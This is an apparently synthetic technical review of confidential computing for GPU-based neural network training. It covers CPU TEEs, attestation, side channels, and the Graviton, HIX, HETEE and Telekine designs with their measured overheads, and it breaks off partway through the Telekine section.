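# Confidential computing for neural network training on GPUs: trusted execution, integrity checks and their limits

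## What a cloud operator can see and change during training

Confidential computing is a family of hardware techniques that protect programs and data while a computer works on them. Encryption protects files on a disk and traffic on a network, but it does not ordinarily protect data in use, because a processor has to decrypt numbers before it can multiply them. Confidential computing moves that decryption into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the processor. The machine's operator, operating system and hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines) cannot read or alter the code and data inside the TEE.

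Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, using a large set of examples. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, which graphics processing units (GPUs) do much faster than ordinary processors (CPUs). *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) reports that GPUs are ten to thirty times faster for image-recognition networks. Many organisations therefore rent GPUs from a cloud provider. But TEEs appeared on CPUs first, and commercial GPUs had none until NVIDIA built one into its 2022 H100 chip. Without a TEE, the customer hands over its data and weights and gets back a file that it cannot easily check.

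### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle thousands or millions of times. Each cycle begins when a program on the CPU reads a batch, a small group of training examples, from disk. If the customer encrypted the files, the program decrypts them now, and the batch sits in the host's main memory as plaintext. The operating system, the hypervisor and any administrator who controls either one can read that memory. Next the driver, the host software that manages the GPU and submits work to it, puts the batch in a buffer that the GPU can fetch from directly. The batch then crosses PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU, still in plaintext, and someone with a probe on the link can copy it. The initial weights make the same trip before the first cycle. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack, Hermes, that recorded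 the packets travelling from CPU to GPU and rebuilt an entire neural network from them.

In the forward pass, the GPU turns the batch into predictions layer by layer. The driver launches a series of GPU programs called kernels, such as one that performs a matrix multiplication. The weights, batch and intermediate values are stored in plaintext in GPU memory. The driver also allocates that memory, so whoever controls the driver can give another program access to the customer's region. They can also replace a kernel the customer requested with a different one.

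GPU memory is much harder to probe than the PCIe link, because modern data-centre GPUs carry their memory inside the same package as the processor. Wang and Oswald note that several research designs leave GPU memory unencrypted for that reason. *CloakLM* (2026) assumes a more determined attacker and argues that hardware probing or a firmware bypass can still recover plaintext weights, even on GPUs that support confidential computing.

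The backward pass compares the predictions with the right answers and computes a gradient, which measures how the error would change with each weight. Gradients are stored in the same plaintext memory. When several GPUs share a job, they also exchange gradients or intermediate values over NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs, or over the data centre's network, and this traffic is exposed too.

Next, another kernel updates the weights by moving each one against its gradient. Any earlier tampering affects the updated weights. If an operator skips a tenth of the steps to save money, or adds a few doctored examples to the batches, the only trace is in the weights, and nobody knows beforehand what the correct weights should be.

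The program also periodically saves a checkpoint so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. It copies all the weights from the GPU across PCIe into host memory and writes them to disk. The model is easiest to steal at this point, because all of it is in host memory, labelled by layer, and the operator can read host memory more easily than any other memory.

The number of people with this access depends on the type of rental. A customer who rents a virtual machine installs its own operating system and driver, so it mainly has to worry about the hypervisor and the hardware. In a managed training service, the provider runs everything. *CloakLM* focuses on deployed models, on the grounds that weights are transient during training and stay on tightly controlled infrastructure. This assumption suits a laboratory with its own data centre but is a poor fit for a cloud tenant.

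### Three aims

Confidentiality means the operator learns nothing about the weights, the data or the intermediate values. Integrity means the operator cannot change the computation without being detected. A design can provide one without the other. For example, a GPU that computes only on masked numbers may still return wrong answers. Recomputing some of the steps may let a customer catch an operator who changes the computation, but it does not stop that operator from reading every training example.

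Availability means that the job runs to the end. No design from Graviton, the first GPU TEE (2018), to NVIDIA's current chips guarantees it, and it is hard to see how one could, since the operator can turn off the machine. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, leave it to ordinary means such as redundancy, service contracts and the use of several cloud providers.

### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

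Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a program, or part of one, in an enclave. *Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, describes the mechanism. The CPU reserves a region of main memory and blocks every access to it from outside an enclave, including by the operating system, the hypervisor and attached devices. The operating system loads the enclave's first code and data page by page, while the CPU computes a hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint, of them. When loading ends, the hash becomes the enclave's measurement, and other software can enter the enclave only through special instructions. The operating system has seen the initial contents, so secrets must be sent later over an encrypted channel.

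Main memory lies outside the processor chip, where a probe could reach it. An engine on the chip therefore encrypts data as it leaves and decrypts it as it returns, so plaintext exists only in the chip's registers and caches.

SGX requires programmers to split an application into trusted and untrusted parts, which is difficult for something as large as a training framework. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP instead protect a whole virtual machine, so the customer can run mostly ordinary software inside it. Each confidential virtual machine has its own encryption key, which the hypervisor never holds. The CPU also protects the virtual machine's registers whenever control passes to the hypervisor. The hypervisor still schedules the virtual machine, allocates its memory and runs its devices.

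Encryption alone does not protect the integrity of memory. The hypervisor decides which physical page each of the virtual machine's addresses maps to. If memory is only encrypted, the hypervisor can save an encrypted page, wait until the virtual machine has written new values, and put the old page back, all without decrypting anything. The virtual machine then computes with stale data. If the page held model weights, the updates made since the page was saved are lost.

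SEV-SNP closes this gap with a table that records which virtual machine owns each physical page and at what address the page belongs. If the hypervisor reassigns a page, the hardware clears its "validated" mark, which only the virtual machine can set again. The next read raises a fault on an address that the virtual machine had already accepted, which can only mean that somebody changed the underlying page. Asad and colleagues say the virtual machine should then shut down.

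TDX gets a similar result with an ownership bit for each small block of memory. Any outside write to the block clears the bit. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) also describes an optional mode that stores a 28-bit check value with each block to detect direct physical changes, but it does not stop a physical attacker from rolling memory back to an earlier state.

Data that leaves the TEE for a disk, a network or a GPU must be protected separately, usually with authenticated encryption, most often AES-GCM. The sender uses a secret key shared with the receiver to encrypt the message and compute a short tag from the result. The receiver recomputes the tag and discards the message if the tags don't match. Someone who changes even one bit in transit cannot produce a matching tag without the key. A replayed old message would still carry a valid tag, so protocols also number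 their messages. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's confidential computing mode uses AES-GCM for copies across PCIe.

### What the customer still has to trust

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. For SGX, it is the processor and the code in the enclave. For TDX, it includes the processor, several pieces of software that Intel signs, and everything the customer runs inside the virtual machine. TDX can run unmodified software, but as Kisand and Randmets (2025) point out in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX*, this usually means trusting a full Linux kernel, many ordinary applications and a lot of third-party code, which is harder to audit than a small enclave.

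With SEV-SNP, the customer trusts AMD's manufacturing, its handling of keys and the firmware of a small security processor on the chip. Researchers have used a chain of firmware flaws to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of first-generation SEV-SNP parts, which let them forge the chip's signed reports. The customer also trusts whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically. In today's clouds, that is typically the same company that runs the hypervisor. Asad and colleagues point out that the customer therefore trusts the company as the machine's host but distrusts it as the hypervisor's operator.

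### Attestation and the release of a key

None of this helps a customer who cannot tell a real TEE from an imitation. Attestation is a signed report that proves to a remote party what the hardware is and what software it has loaded. Cheng and colleagues describe how this exchange works in TDX.

1. The customer's server sends a nonce, a random number for one use only, to a small program inside the virtual machine.
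2. The program requests a report from the CPU. The report contains the nonce, the version of the protective firmware, and measurements of the software that the virtual machine has loaded.
3. An Intel enclave on the same machine confirms that the report comes from this CPU and signs it.
4. The customer's server checks that the signature leads back to Intel through a chain of certificates, that Intel has revoked none of the keys, that the firmware is current, and that the nonce is the one it sent. It then compares the measurements with reference values.
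5. If everything matches, the server sends the key that decrypts the customer's disk partition.

The encrypted partition can hold the data set, the code and the starting weights, so the operator stores only ciphertext until the checks succeed. The program can also put the fingerprint of a fresh public key into the attestation report, which ties the encrypted channel to this virtual machine. Otherwise, an operator could forward the request to a genuine machine elsewhere and return its answer.

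A measurement identifies software but does not show that the software is trustworthy. It may also cover less than a customer expects. In a typical SEV-SNP launch, it covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial RAM disk, the boot settings and the initial processor state. It does not cover a training script that the machine downloads after boot, unless the measured software checks the script itself. TDX provides additional registers in which software can record what it loads later. The customer also needs the correct reference value to compare against, which requires building every component so that it is identical byte for byte, since one embedded timestamp changes the hash. A GPU TEE adds a report from the GPU, which the customer must also check.

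### Side channels

A side channel leaks information through timing, sizes, memory traffic or power use rather than through the data itself. SGX encrypts the contents of memory but does not hide which addresses a program accesses. A hostile operating system can exploit this by revoking access to an enclave's memory pages and recording which ones the enclave then tries to access. The sequence of accesses shows the path the program takes, which can reveal information about secret data if the path depends on it.

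Neural networks reveal less about their data through memory accesses than most programs do, because a matrix multiplication touches the same addresses in the same order whatever the numbers are. Some other operations can depend on the data. For example, the common function ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and code that implements it with a branch behaves differently for different inputs. Programmers can rewrite those parts to remove this dependence. Duy and colleagues cite an overhead of 0.02% for one such version of image-network training, against an average slowdown of 21.8 times for a tool that handles arbitrary programs. The rewriting protects the data, but not necessarily the design of the network, because the number and size of the layers still show in the pattern of work. The same survey lists attacks that recovered network designs from shared caches, GPU performance counters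 and power use.

### Why training did not stay on the CPU

The simplest plan, running all of training inside an enclave without the GPU, was nearly impossible on early SGX because it had too little protected memory. Early SGX reserved at most 128 MB, and *Plinius* (2021), a system for training models with SGX, gives the usable amount as 93.5 MB. At four bytes per weight, that holds about 23 million weights and nothing else. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the period, has about 25 million weights, and training also needs memory for the gradients, the intermediate values and the batch.

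An enclave can exceed the limit, but the system then has to encrypt pages, move them to ordinary memory, and fetch and verify them again when the program needs them. In *Privado* (2018), which measured prediction rather than training, this swapping caused most of the slowdown for models above 90 MB. The small network SqueezeNet ran faster than the baseline until a batch of three images pushed it over the limit. *SGX-LKL* (2019), which describes a system for running ordinary Linux programs in enclaves, measured TensorFlow training in a software-only mode with a 12.5 GB enclave, nearly 140 times what the hardware offered, so that swapping would not affect the results.

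The limit on enclave size came from the way the CPU protected memory. To detect tampering and replay, even by someone with a probe, the CPU kept a tree of check values and counters over the protected memory, and consulting the tree added memory traffic. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that another level of the tree would protect eight times as much memory but add to that traffic. Intel dropped the tree for its server chips. Enclaves could then grow to 512 GB, according to *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025), but they lost the hardware's protection against physical tampering and replay. Confidential virtual machines have no fixed enclave size, and *OTRO* (2026) puts their capacity at several terabytes.

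Solving the memory problem weakened security and left the arithmetic problem in place. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) still calls the execution engines of CPU enclaves "fundamentally unsuited" to the dense matrix multiplication in modern language models. Memory encryption made matters worse on early SGX, for which *Citadel* (2021) reports a two- to threefold slowdown compared with unprotected execution. *GOAT* (2020), an early version of the GINN system, identifies deep network training as a case where SGX's limits are especially severe.

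That left two routes. One extends the TEE to the GPU, so that the host can no longer reach the GPU's memory or commands. The GPU must help set up a secure channel, and in 2021 Duy and colleagues knew of no commercial accelerator that could. The other route keeps the GPU untrusted and uses a small enclave to hide data from it or check its results. *Slalom* (2018) did both for predictions. The enclave masks its data, sends the matrix arithmetic to a faster untrusted processor, and verifies the answers. For a 50-layer network, a wrong result has less than one chance in 22 billion of passing the check. However, Slalom relies on fixed weights, and training changes them at every step.

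## The first trusted GPU designs, 2018 to 2020: Graviton, HIX and HETEE

The driver controls everything a GPU does, and on an ordinary server it is part of the operating system, which confidential computing customers don't trust. A GPU TEE therefore has to remove or limit the driver's control. Between 2018 and 2020, Graviton did this by changing the GPU, HIX by changing the CPU and its link to the GPU, and HETEE by moving the GPUs into a separate protected box.

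### Graviton: checks inside the GPU

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) starts from how a driver manages GPU memory. A program submits commands through one or more channels, which are queues with their own address space. Page tables map each address in that space to a physical page of GPU memory. On an ordinary GPU the driver writes these tables, so a hostile driver can give another program access to the customer's memory.

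SGX prevents the equivalent attack on a CPU by checking address translations. Volos and colleagues rejected this for GPUs, which lose a lot of speed when translation slows down. They also rejected memory encryption with a tree of check values, because it would use memory capacity and bandwidth. Instead, they put the checks in the command processor, which reads commands from the channels and passes them to the compute and copy engines. Their design also changes the PCIe controller slightly, but leaves the cores, the memory controller and the translation hardware unchanged.

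Graviton divides GPU memory into three regions. The host can read and write the unprotected region, which holds items such as synchronisation buffers. The protected region holds the customer's code, data and page tables, and the PCIe controller blocks the host from reaching it directly. Only the command processor can use the hidden region, where it stores keys and an ownership record for each 4 KB page. On a GPU with 6 GB of memory, these records take up 12 MB.

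The driver still determines where each object goes, but it must request page-table updates from the command processor. The command processor rejects the request if the page belongs to another customer. Otherwise it locks the page and returns an authenticated summary that the customer's software can use to confirm that its data is in the protected region. To release a locked page, the driver needs an authorisation code that only the holder of the customer's key can compute. A crashed program cannot supply that code, so the command processor also accepts unauthorised requests to destroy a whole channel. This lets a hostile driver kill a job, but the command processor erases the channel's pages in the process, so the driver cannot read the job's data.

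The customer's program runs in a CPU enclave with a modified CUDA runtime, the library through which programs use NVIDIA GPUs. To open a session, the runtime generates a key pair and sends the public key to the GPU through the untrusted driver. The GPU's command processor creates a new channel key, encrypts it with that public key and returns it in a signed report, which also gives the firmware version and shows whether debugging is on. The signature traces back to a secret that the manufacturer burned into the chip. After checking the report, the runtime decrypts the channel key and uses it to protect every command with AES-GCM. A counter in the encryption exposes any command that the driver drops, replays or reorders.

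Data takes a longer route, because Graviton adds no hardware for decrypting bulk transfers:

1. The runtime loads a small decryption kernel into protected memory, asks the command processor for its hash, and compares the hash with the expected value.
2. The enclave encrypts the training batch with a fresh key and writes the ciphertext to ordinary host memory.
3. An encrypted command makes the GPU's copy engine fetch the ciphertext over PCIe.
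4. Another encrypted command launches the decryption kernel and gives it the data key and the expected authentication tag.
5. The kernel checks the tag and decrypts the batch in place.

The training kernels then work on plaintext inside the GPU.

### What Graviton cost

Outsiders cannot reprogram the command processor of a commercial GPU, so Volos and colleagues emulated the new commands on existing NVIDIA cards. Each command raised an interrupt, and the host carried out the checks by reading and writing GPU memory over PCIe. This exaggerates the overhead of the checks. But the customer's program did not run inside SGX, so the results leave out any overhead from the enclave.

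Graviton added 17% overhead to the training of a small 11-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a data set of 60,000 tiny pictures. It added 33% to the training of a small autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Both networks reached the same accuracy as without protection. The overhead for BlackScholes, an option-pricing program, was 26%.

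The 17% figure assumes hardware that the emulation did not have. In the emulation, the classifier's training phase slowed by 53%. About three quarters of that slowdown came from authenticating commands, because the network launches a short kernel for every layer of every batch. Volos and colleagues then estimated an overall slowdown of 17% by assuming a decryption engine in the command processor that would cut the time to decrypt a command from 3 microseconds to about 30 nanoseconds.

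With that engine, encrypting the traffic remained the main source of overhead. An ordinary copy of 64 MB to the GPU took 11 milliseconds, and the protected copy took 177. Most of the extra time went on computing authentication hashes on the CPU and decrypting AES on the GPU, because neither chip had instructions for its task. A training job therefore slows down less if it does more arithmetic per byte copied. The autoencoder's layers are simple, so copying takes up more of each step. Larger networks should slow down less by this reasoning, but they often need several GPUs, and Volos and colleagues left communication between GPUs to future work.

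### HIX: the driver in an enclave

Graviton needs a new GPU. HIX, which Jang, Tang and colleagues described in *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (2019), works with existing GPUs and changes the CPU side instead. A CPU controls a GPU by reading and writing a special range of addresses, and the hardware forwards these reads and writes over PCIe to the GPU's registers and memory. HIX reserves that range for a single "GPU enclave", which contains the driver's main functions. The operating system keeps only minor jobs, such as assigning virtual addresses.

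The operating system could still try to redirect the enclave's traffic, either by remapping the addresses or by changing the PCIe routing. HIX guards against remapping by adding SGX instructions that record which enclave owns the GPU and where its addresses belong. The CPU checks new translations against this record. HIX also modifies the root complex, which connects the CPU to PCIe devices, so that it discards any request to change the route once an enclave owns the GPU. The enclave verifies the GPU's built-in start-up code and resets the GPU, in case somebody tampered with it earlier. If the operating system kills the enclave, the GPU stays locked until the machine restarts from cold, which clears the GPU's memory.

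The customer's program runs in its own enclave and agrees on a key with both the GPU enclave and the GPU. The program encrypts each batch once. The GPU copies the ciphertext directly from shared memory and decrypts it with a kernel, much as in Graviton.

Jang and colleagues emulated the altered CPU in software and connected it to a real GPU, a GeForce GTX 580 with 1.5 GB of memory, which they chose because an open-source driver supported it. On nine programs from the Rodinia benchmark suite, HIX was 26% slower on average, but the results varied widely. Gaussian elimination barely slowed, while a path-finding program that copies 256 MB to the GPU took two and a half times as long. A few short programs ran faster because HIX started up more quickly than the baseline, which lowers the average slowdown. Back propagation, the algorithm behind the backward pass, slowed by 81.5%, but that test lasted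 well under a second and spent much of its time copying. Nobody trained a complete network on HIX, so the best indication for training is the multiplication of two large matrices, which slowed by 6.3%.

### HETEE: a separate box for the GPUs

Graviton and HIX both need a chip maker to change a product. HETEE, which Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2020) describe in *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment*, avoids this by pooling a server rack's GPUs behind a PCIe switch. A security controller, a small separate computer, configures the switch. The switch attaches a GPU to one of the rack's servers for ordinary work, but for confidential work the controller moves the GPU into an enclave inside HETEE, where the servers can no longer address it.

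*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) presents an earlier version of HETEE and describes how a customer uses it. After attesting the controller, the customer sends it encrypted and signed tasks through a queue in memory. This queue is the host's only interface to the controller. The tasks contain both the training program and the data. HETEE decrypts the tasks, runs them and returns encrypted results.

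A GPU that switches between ordinary and confidential work must not keep data from one when it starts the other. In the 2019 tests, cutting the power cleared everything but took minutes. Custom kernels wiped 12 GB of GPU memory in 44 milliseconds, but software cannot reach every hidden buffer on the chip. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume that the GPU's own firmware clears the rest on a full reset.

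The 2020 version reports a throughput loss of at most 2.17% for inference and 0.95% for training on ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers. The 2019 prototype lost an average of 12.34% for inference and 9.87% for training across six networks. The difference does not measure progress between versions, because the 2020 figures cover only ResNet152, an easy case that does a lot of arithmetic per image. ResNet152 lost only 1 to 7% in single-GPU inference on the 2019 prototype. AlexNet, with eight layers, lost 40% when it processed 16 images at a time and 6% when it processed 64.

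The 2019 prototype also allowed speed measurements but did not provide security. NVIDIA's driver did not run on the controller's processor, so the controller decrypted each task and handed it back to the untrusted host for execution. Zhu and colleagues priced the controller, switches and circuit board needed to serve eight GPUs at $2,779, when a single Tesla V100 cost $8,699.

### Where to put the driver

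| | Graviton | HIX | HETEE (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware that must change | GPU command processor and PCIe controller | CPU and PCIe root complex | No chips, but a new box with a controller and switch |
| Location of the driver | Untrusted operating system | CPU enclave | Small server inside the box |
| GPU memory encrypted | No | No | No |
| What a probe on PCIe gives an attacker | Ciphertext | Encrypted data but readable commands, and a way to inject false ones | Ciphertext outside the box, plaintext inside it |

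GPU drivers are large, and any flaw in a trusted driver can undo the protection. Graviton keeps the driver out of the trusted computing base, so the GPU must withstand anything a hostile driver sends it. HIX trusts the driver code in its enclave, and all the customers who share a GPU depend on that one enclave. The 2019 version of HETEE had a similar weakness, because the driver ran on the security controller. In the 2020 version, each enclave has its own small server that runs the driver and the machine-learning software, so the controller needs much less code. Zhu and colleagues isolate these enclaves from one another in hardware, which should keep one customer's faulty driver from affecting the others.

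Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) survey 51 TEE designs for accelerators in *SoK* and argue that a TEE often does not need to contain the driver. A driver can allocate memory and schedule work without seeing the memory's contents, so a design can encrypt the sensitive data and leave the driver outside. They consider a protected driver necessary only in some cases, such as when the designer cannot modify the hardware or firmware. Even so, 23 of the 51 designs place the driver inside a CPU TEE. NVIDIA's H100 also uses this arrangement, and its driver runs in the customer's confidential virtual machine.

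The designs differ more in how they handle physical access. None of them encrypts GPU memory, according to Wang and Oswald's comparison. Graviton relies on the GPU's package to keep probes out. HIX's threat model excludes physical attacks on the GPU and PCIe, and Jang and colleagues concede that someone who reaches the GPU's memory can read the customer's data. HETEE relies on its enclosure, which *T-Edge* (2024), a paper on trusted computing for edge devices, describes as a tamper-resistant chassis that detects and responds to intrusion. The 2019 HETEE paper suggests measures up to self-destructing circuits. The customer must then trust whoever builds and installs the box, as well as the chip makers.

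### Hardware nobody sold, and timing nobody hid

In 2020 a customer could not rent a GPU with any of these protections. Graviton needed a GPU maker to adopt it, HIX needed a CPU maker, and HETEE needed a cloud provider to install a new kind of equipment in its racks. Wang and Oswald note that hardware changes take a long time to reach production, and that this pushed later researchers towards software-only designs such as Honeycomb (2023), which checks GPU programs before they run.

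Volos and colleagues, who designed Graviton, and Jang and colleagues, who designed HIX, also exclude side channels such as timing from their threat models. An operator watching a Graviton GPU cannot read the commands, but can see when each one arrives and how much data each copy moves. That pattern can reveal the neural network's architecture. HETEE hides more, because the kernel launches happen inside its box. Zhu and colleagues say the host sees only a task's total running time and the intervals between uploads, though they left a thorough analysis of these leaks to later work. Telekine, also published in 2020, was designed to hide the timing itself.

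## Telekine, 2020: hiding the timing of GPU work

Even with a GPU TEE like Graviton, the host can see when each kernel ends, because the GPU then sends the CPU a signal called an interrupt. Kernels in the same queue run one after another, so the gaps between interrupts show roughly how long each one took. *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) showed that an operator could use these times to guess what an encrypted image contained, and presented a system to hide the timing.

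### Guessing an image from kernel times

The attack targeted a ResNet-50 network already trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Each layer of the network corresponds roughly to one kernel. Hunt and colleagues timed each kernel on many images, then trained a second model to predict an image's class from those times alone. An attacker can train this second model on its own images, without the victim's.

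With two possible classes, the timing model picked the right one 78% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 55% for three classes and 42% for four. With 30 classes, it was still more than 1.9 times as accurate as guessing, which is right about 3% of the time. The attack narrows down the subject of the picture but doesn't reconstruct it. That matters most when there are only a few possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Predictions from the network's total running time were hardly better than guessing, so the useful information was in the pattern of timings across layers.

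These results come from AMD GPUs. In preliminary tests, the same attack was much weaker on NVIDIA GPUs, which dominate neural network training. Hunt and colleagues took their timings from a function in the GPU's runtime library because that was easier than recording operating system interrupts, so the timings only approximate what a hostile operator would see.

### Why the running time depends on the image

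Hunt and colleagues suspected that the time a matrix multiplication takes varies with the image, even though the number of operations does not, because hardware can take a shortcut when multiplying by zero. They tested this by changing the network's weights. When every weight was zero, the attack's accuracy fell almost to chance, which fits this explanation, since every image then produces the same values inside the network. The attack worked best on a network with random weights and second best on the trained one.

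The trained network had no zero weights, so its zeros came from the intermediate values. In many image classifiers, ReLU creates these zeros by replacing negative values with zero. Which values are negative depends on the features the layer detects in the image, so photographs of a dog and a truck produce different numbers of zeros in different layers.

Later work supports this account. *FeatureBleed* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) traced timing differences to zero-skipping on Intel processors and also reproduced the differences on an NVIDIA A100. Software can cause similar leaks. *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (Shukla, Alam and colleagues, 2022) found one in the CPU code of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The code for max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window of an image, contained a branch that made its running time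 depend on the values.

Shukla and colleagues removed their leak with two extra lines of code. Zero-skipping is much harder to give up. Asher and colleagues estimate that disabling it on Intel's matrix accelerator would double the running time and raise the energy per operation by up to 25%. Telekine therefore leaves the kernels as they are and hides when they start and stop.

### From inference to training

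Hunt and colleagues tested their attack only on inference with a trained network. Training differs in ways that mostly make the attack harder. The GPU processes all the images in a batch together in each kernel, so the attacker gets one timing measurement per layer for the whole batch.

Batching alone doesn't protect the data. When all 32 images in a batch came from one of four classes, the timing model identified the class 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a single image, because a larger batch amplifies timing differences and averages out unusual images. Mixing classes lowered the accuracy to 50% when 80% of the batch came from the main class and to 33% when 40% did, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was still 29% when the main class's share was 25%, but such a batch has, on average, equally many images from each class, so it hardly has a main class.

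Training batches are usually far more mixed than this. If a program shuffles ImageNet and draws 64 images, the batch rarely contains more than two from any one class. The weights also change at every step, and a GPU TEE keeps them secret, so the attacker cannot build a timing model by running its own images through the current network.

Some training jobs may be more exposed, such as when a hospital adapts a network to scans of a single disease. The batches would vary little, and an operator might learn what kind of data they contain. Training also uses each example many times, which lets an attacker take repeated measurements. Hunt and colleagues did not test these cases, so how much kernel timing reveals about training data is uncertain.

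The case for hiding timing is stronger when the goal is to protect the network's design. Every training step repeats the same sequence of layers, so an observer can average timings over thousands of steps. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes an earlier attack that targeted training for this reason. A spy program shared a GPU with the victim, slowed the victim down by launching extra kernels, and worked out the layers' types and settings from the delays. An operator who can read completion interrupts would not need a spy program.

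### A stream with a fixed schedule

Telekine runs the training program and the GPU's runtime library on the client, a computer that the customer trusts and that doesn't need a GPU. The GPU stays in the provider's data centre. A library called libTelekine intercepts the program's GPU calls, encrypts them with AES-GCM and sends them over the network to the cloud server, where a small program called the relay passes them to the GPU. The customer doesn't have to trust the relay, because only the client and the GPU hold the keys and tampering can be detected as in Graviton.

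The client could instead run in a CPU TEE in the same data centre, closer to the GPU. Hunt and colleagues decided against this because Intel and Arm excluded side channels from their TEEs' protection. Rewriting a large application so that its behaviour doesn't depend on secret data is difficult, and doing so made one data-analytics system 1.6 to 46 times slower. They note that Telekine could use a CPU TEE that protected against side channels.

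Encryption doesn't hide the type of a command. The CPU launches a kernel by writing to a queue on the GPU, while the GPU's copy hardware moves bulk data, so the host can tell launches from copies. On an ordinary GPU, launches and copies share a stream, a queue whose commands run in order. A copy that follows a kernel has to wait for the kernel, so the start of the copy reveals when the kernel finished.

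Telekine replaces this arrangement with what Hunt and colleagues call a data-oblivious stream. It consists of two ordinary GPU streams, one for the application's kernels and one for copies, and the copy stream never waits for the kernel stream. libTelekine converts all the program's GPU requests into kernel launches and copies. It makes all commands of each type the same size by padding each launch to 320 bytes and splitting or padding copies into 1 MB pieces.

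libTelekine then sends the commands on a fixed schedule. For neural network training, it sent 512 launches every 15 milliseconds, and 1 MB of data in each direction every 30 milliseconds. If the program has no kernel ready, libTelekine sends launches that do nothing. If there is no data to move, it sends dummy data. Extra work waits for the next free slot.

The program still needs its data to arrive before the kernel that uses it, and the two streams can't wait for each other openly. Telekine coordinates them inside protected GPU memory, where the host cannot look. A batch goes through these steps:

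1. The program asks to copy a batch to the GPU. libTelekine assigns the copy a buffer and a unique tag, and queues a small "copy in" kernel that loops until the tag appears in the buffer.
2. libTelekine encrypts the batch and sends it to unprotected GPU memory in the next scheduled slots. A kernel on the copy stream decrypts it into the protected buffer and writes the tag.
3. The "copy in" kernel finds the tag and moves the batch to where the program expects it. The training kernel is next in the queue and starts immediately, and the host gets no sign that it has started.
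4. A "copy out" kernel, queued behind the training kernel, puts the result in another protected buffer and adds a second tag.
5. In every scheduled slot, the GPU encrypts the contents of that buffer and sends them to the client, whether or not the result is ready. The client decrypts them and checks the tag. If the tag is wrong, the client discards the data and tries again in the next slot.

The last step replaces the completion interrupt. The host sees data leaving the GPU at the same rate before and after the kernel finishes, and only the client can tell which message contains the result. The operator can delay messages, but the delay doesn't depend on the customer's data, so it reveals nothing about that data. The host can no longer measure a separate running time for each layer, which the timing model used as input. Hunt and colleagues used the same schedule for all three networks they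 trained, so it also hides the sequence of layers.

### What Telekine cost

Hunt and colleagues trained three image classifiers on an AMD Radeon RX Vega 64 with the machine-learning library MXNet. The client was a separate computer, and they limited its connection to 1 gigabit per second and added delay to imitate a distant data centre. The table gives the extra running time compared with an unprotected program on the same machine as the GPU.

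| | ResNet-50 | InceptionV3 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands sent over the network, 10 ms round trip | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| With encryption added | 15% | 7% | 16% |
| With the fixed schedule added (full Telekine) | 19% | 10% | 22% |
| Full Telekine, 30 ms round trip | 44% | 16% | 49% |
| Full Telekine, 50 ms round trip | 62% | 30% | 109% |
| Full Telekine, client in Dallas and GPU in Austin (12 ms) | 23% | 8% | 20% |

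The fixed schedule added only three to six percentage points to the overhead. With a round trip of 10 milliseconds, about half or more of the overhead came from moving the program away from the GPU, and the total grew quickly with distance. Hunt and colleagues measured a round trip of 30 milliseconds between their client and an Amazon data centre, so 30 is more realistic than 10 for many customers.

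InceptionV3 had the lowest overhead because it computes for longer on each batch. Judging by the baseline speeds, it needed about 1.5 seconds per batch, compared with around half a second for the other two networks. The same effect appeared in a test program that copied 16 MB to the GPU, ran an artificial kernel, and copied 16 MB back. The overhead was nearly eightfold with 0.14 seconds of computation and 22% with 4.4 seconds.

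The training figures also depend on changes that Hunt and colleagues made to MXNet. They sent each pixel value as one byte instead of four and removed unnecessary waits for the GPU, which take longer when the GPU is far away.

The overhead was much higher for inference on small batches. A single image took 273 milliseconds on ResNet-50, compared with 20 without Telekine. With 256 images per batch, the overhead fell to 21%. Over a network connection between Dallas and Austin, Telekine was about as fast as the unprotected service for batches of 64, partly because that service also had to receive its images over the network.

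On one GPU, Telekine increased the running time of graph algorithms by 18% for breadth-first search (which explores a network outward from a starting point), 21% for finding shortest paths and 29% for PageRank (which scores the importance of each point). With two GPUs, the increase was 38% for breadth-first search and 41% for shortest paths, because the GPUs exchange data after each round and Telekine sends that data to the client and back. Hunt and colleagues left direct copies over NVLink to future work, since these would also need a fixed schedule.

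This is a serious obstacle for large models, which need many GPUs that exchange data constantly. Telekine's constant traffic also takes a lot of bandwidth: the training schedule used 533 megabits per second for data, or about 5.8 terabytes a day, much of it dummy data. It delivered about 33 MB per second to the GPU, enough for ResNet-50, which used about 20. A faster GPU would need a faster connection. Text takes up far fewer bytes than images for the same amount of computation, so training data for a language model should need less bandwidth. Saving the model would be slow, though, because a 100 GB checkpoint would take about 50 minutes to reach the client at 33 MB per second.

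### What Telekine takes for granted

Telekine needs a GPU TEE. Hunt and colleagues had none to test it on, so they simulated its overhead by having the relay decrypt the launch commands. Their prototype is therefore useful for measuring speed but doesn't protect anything.

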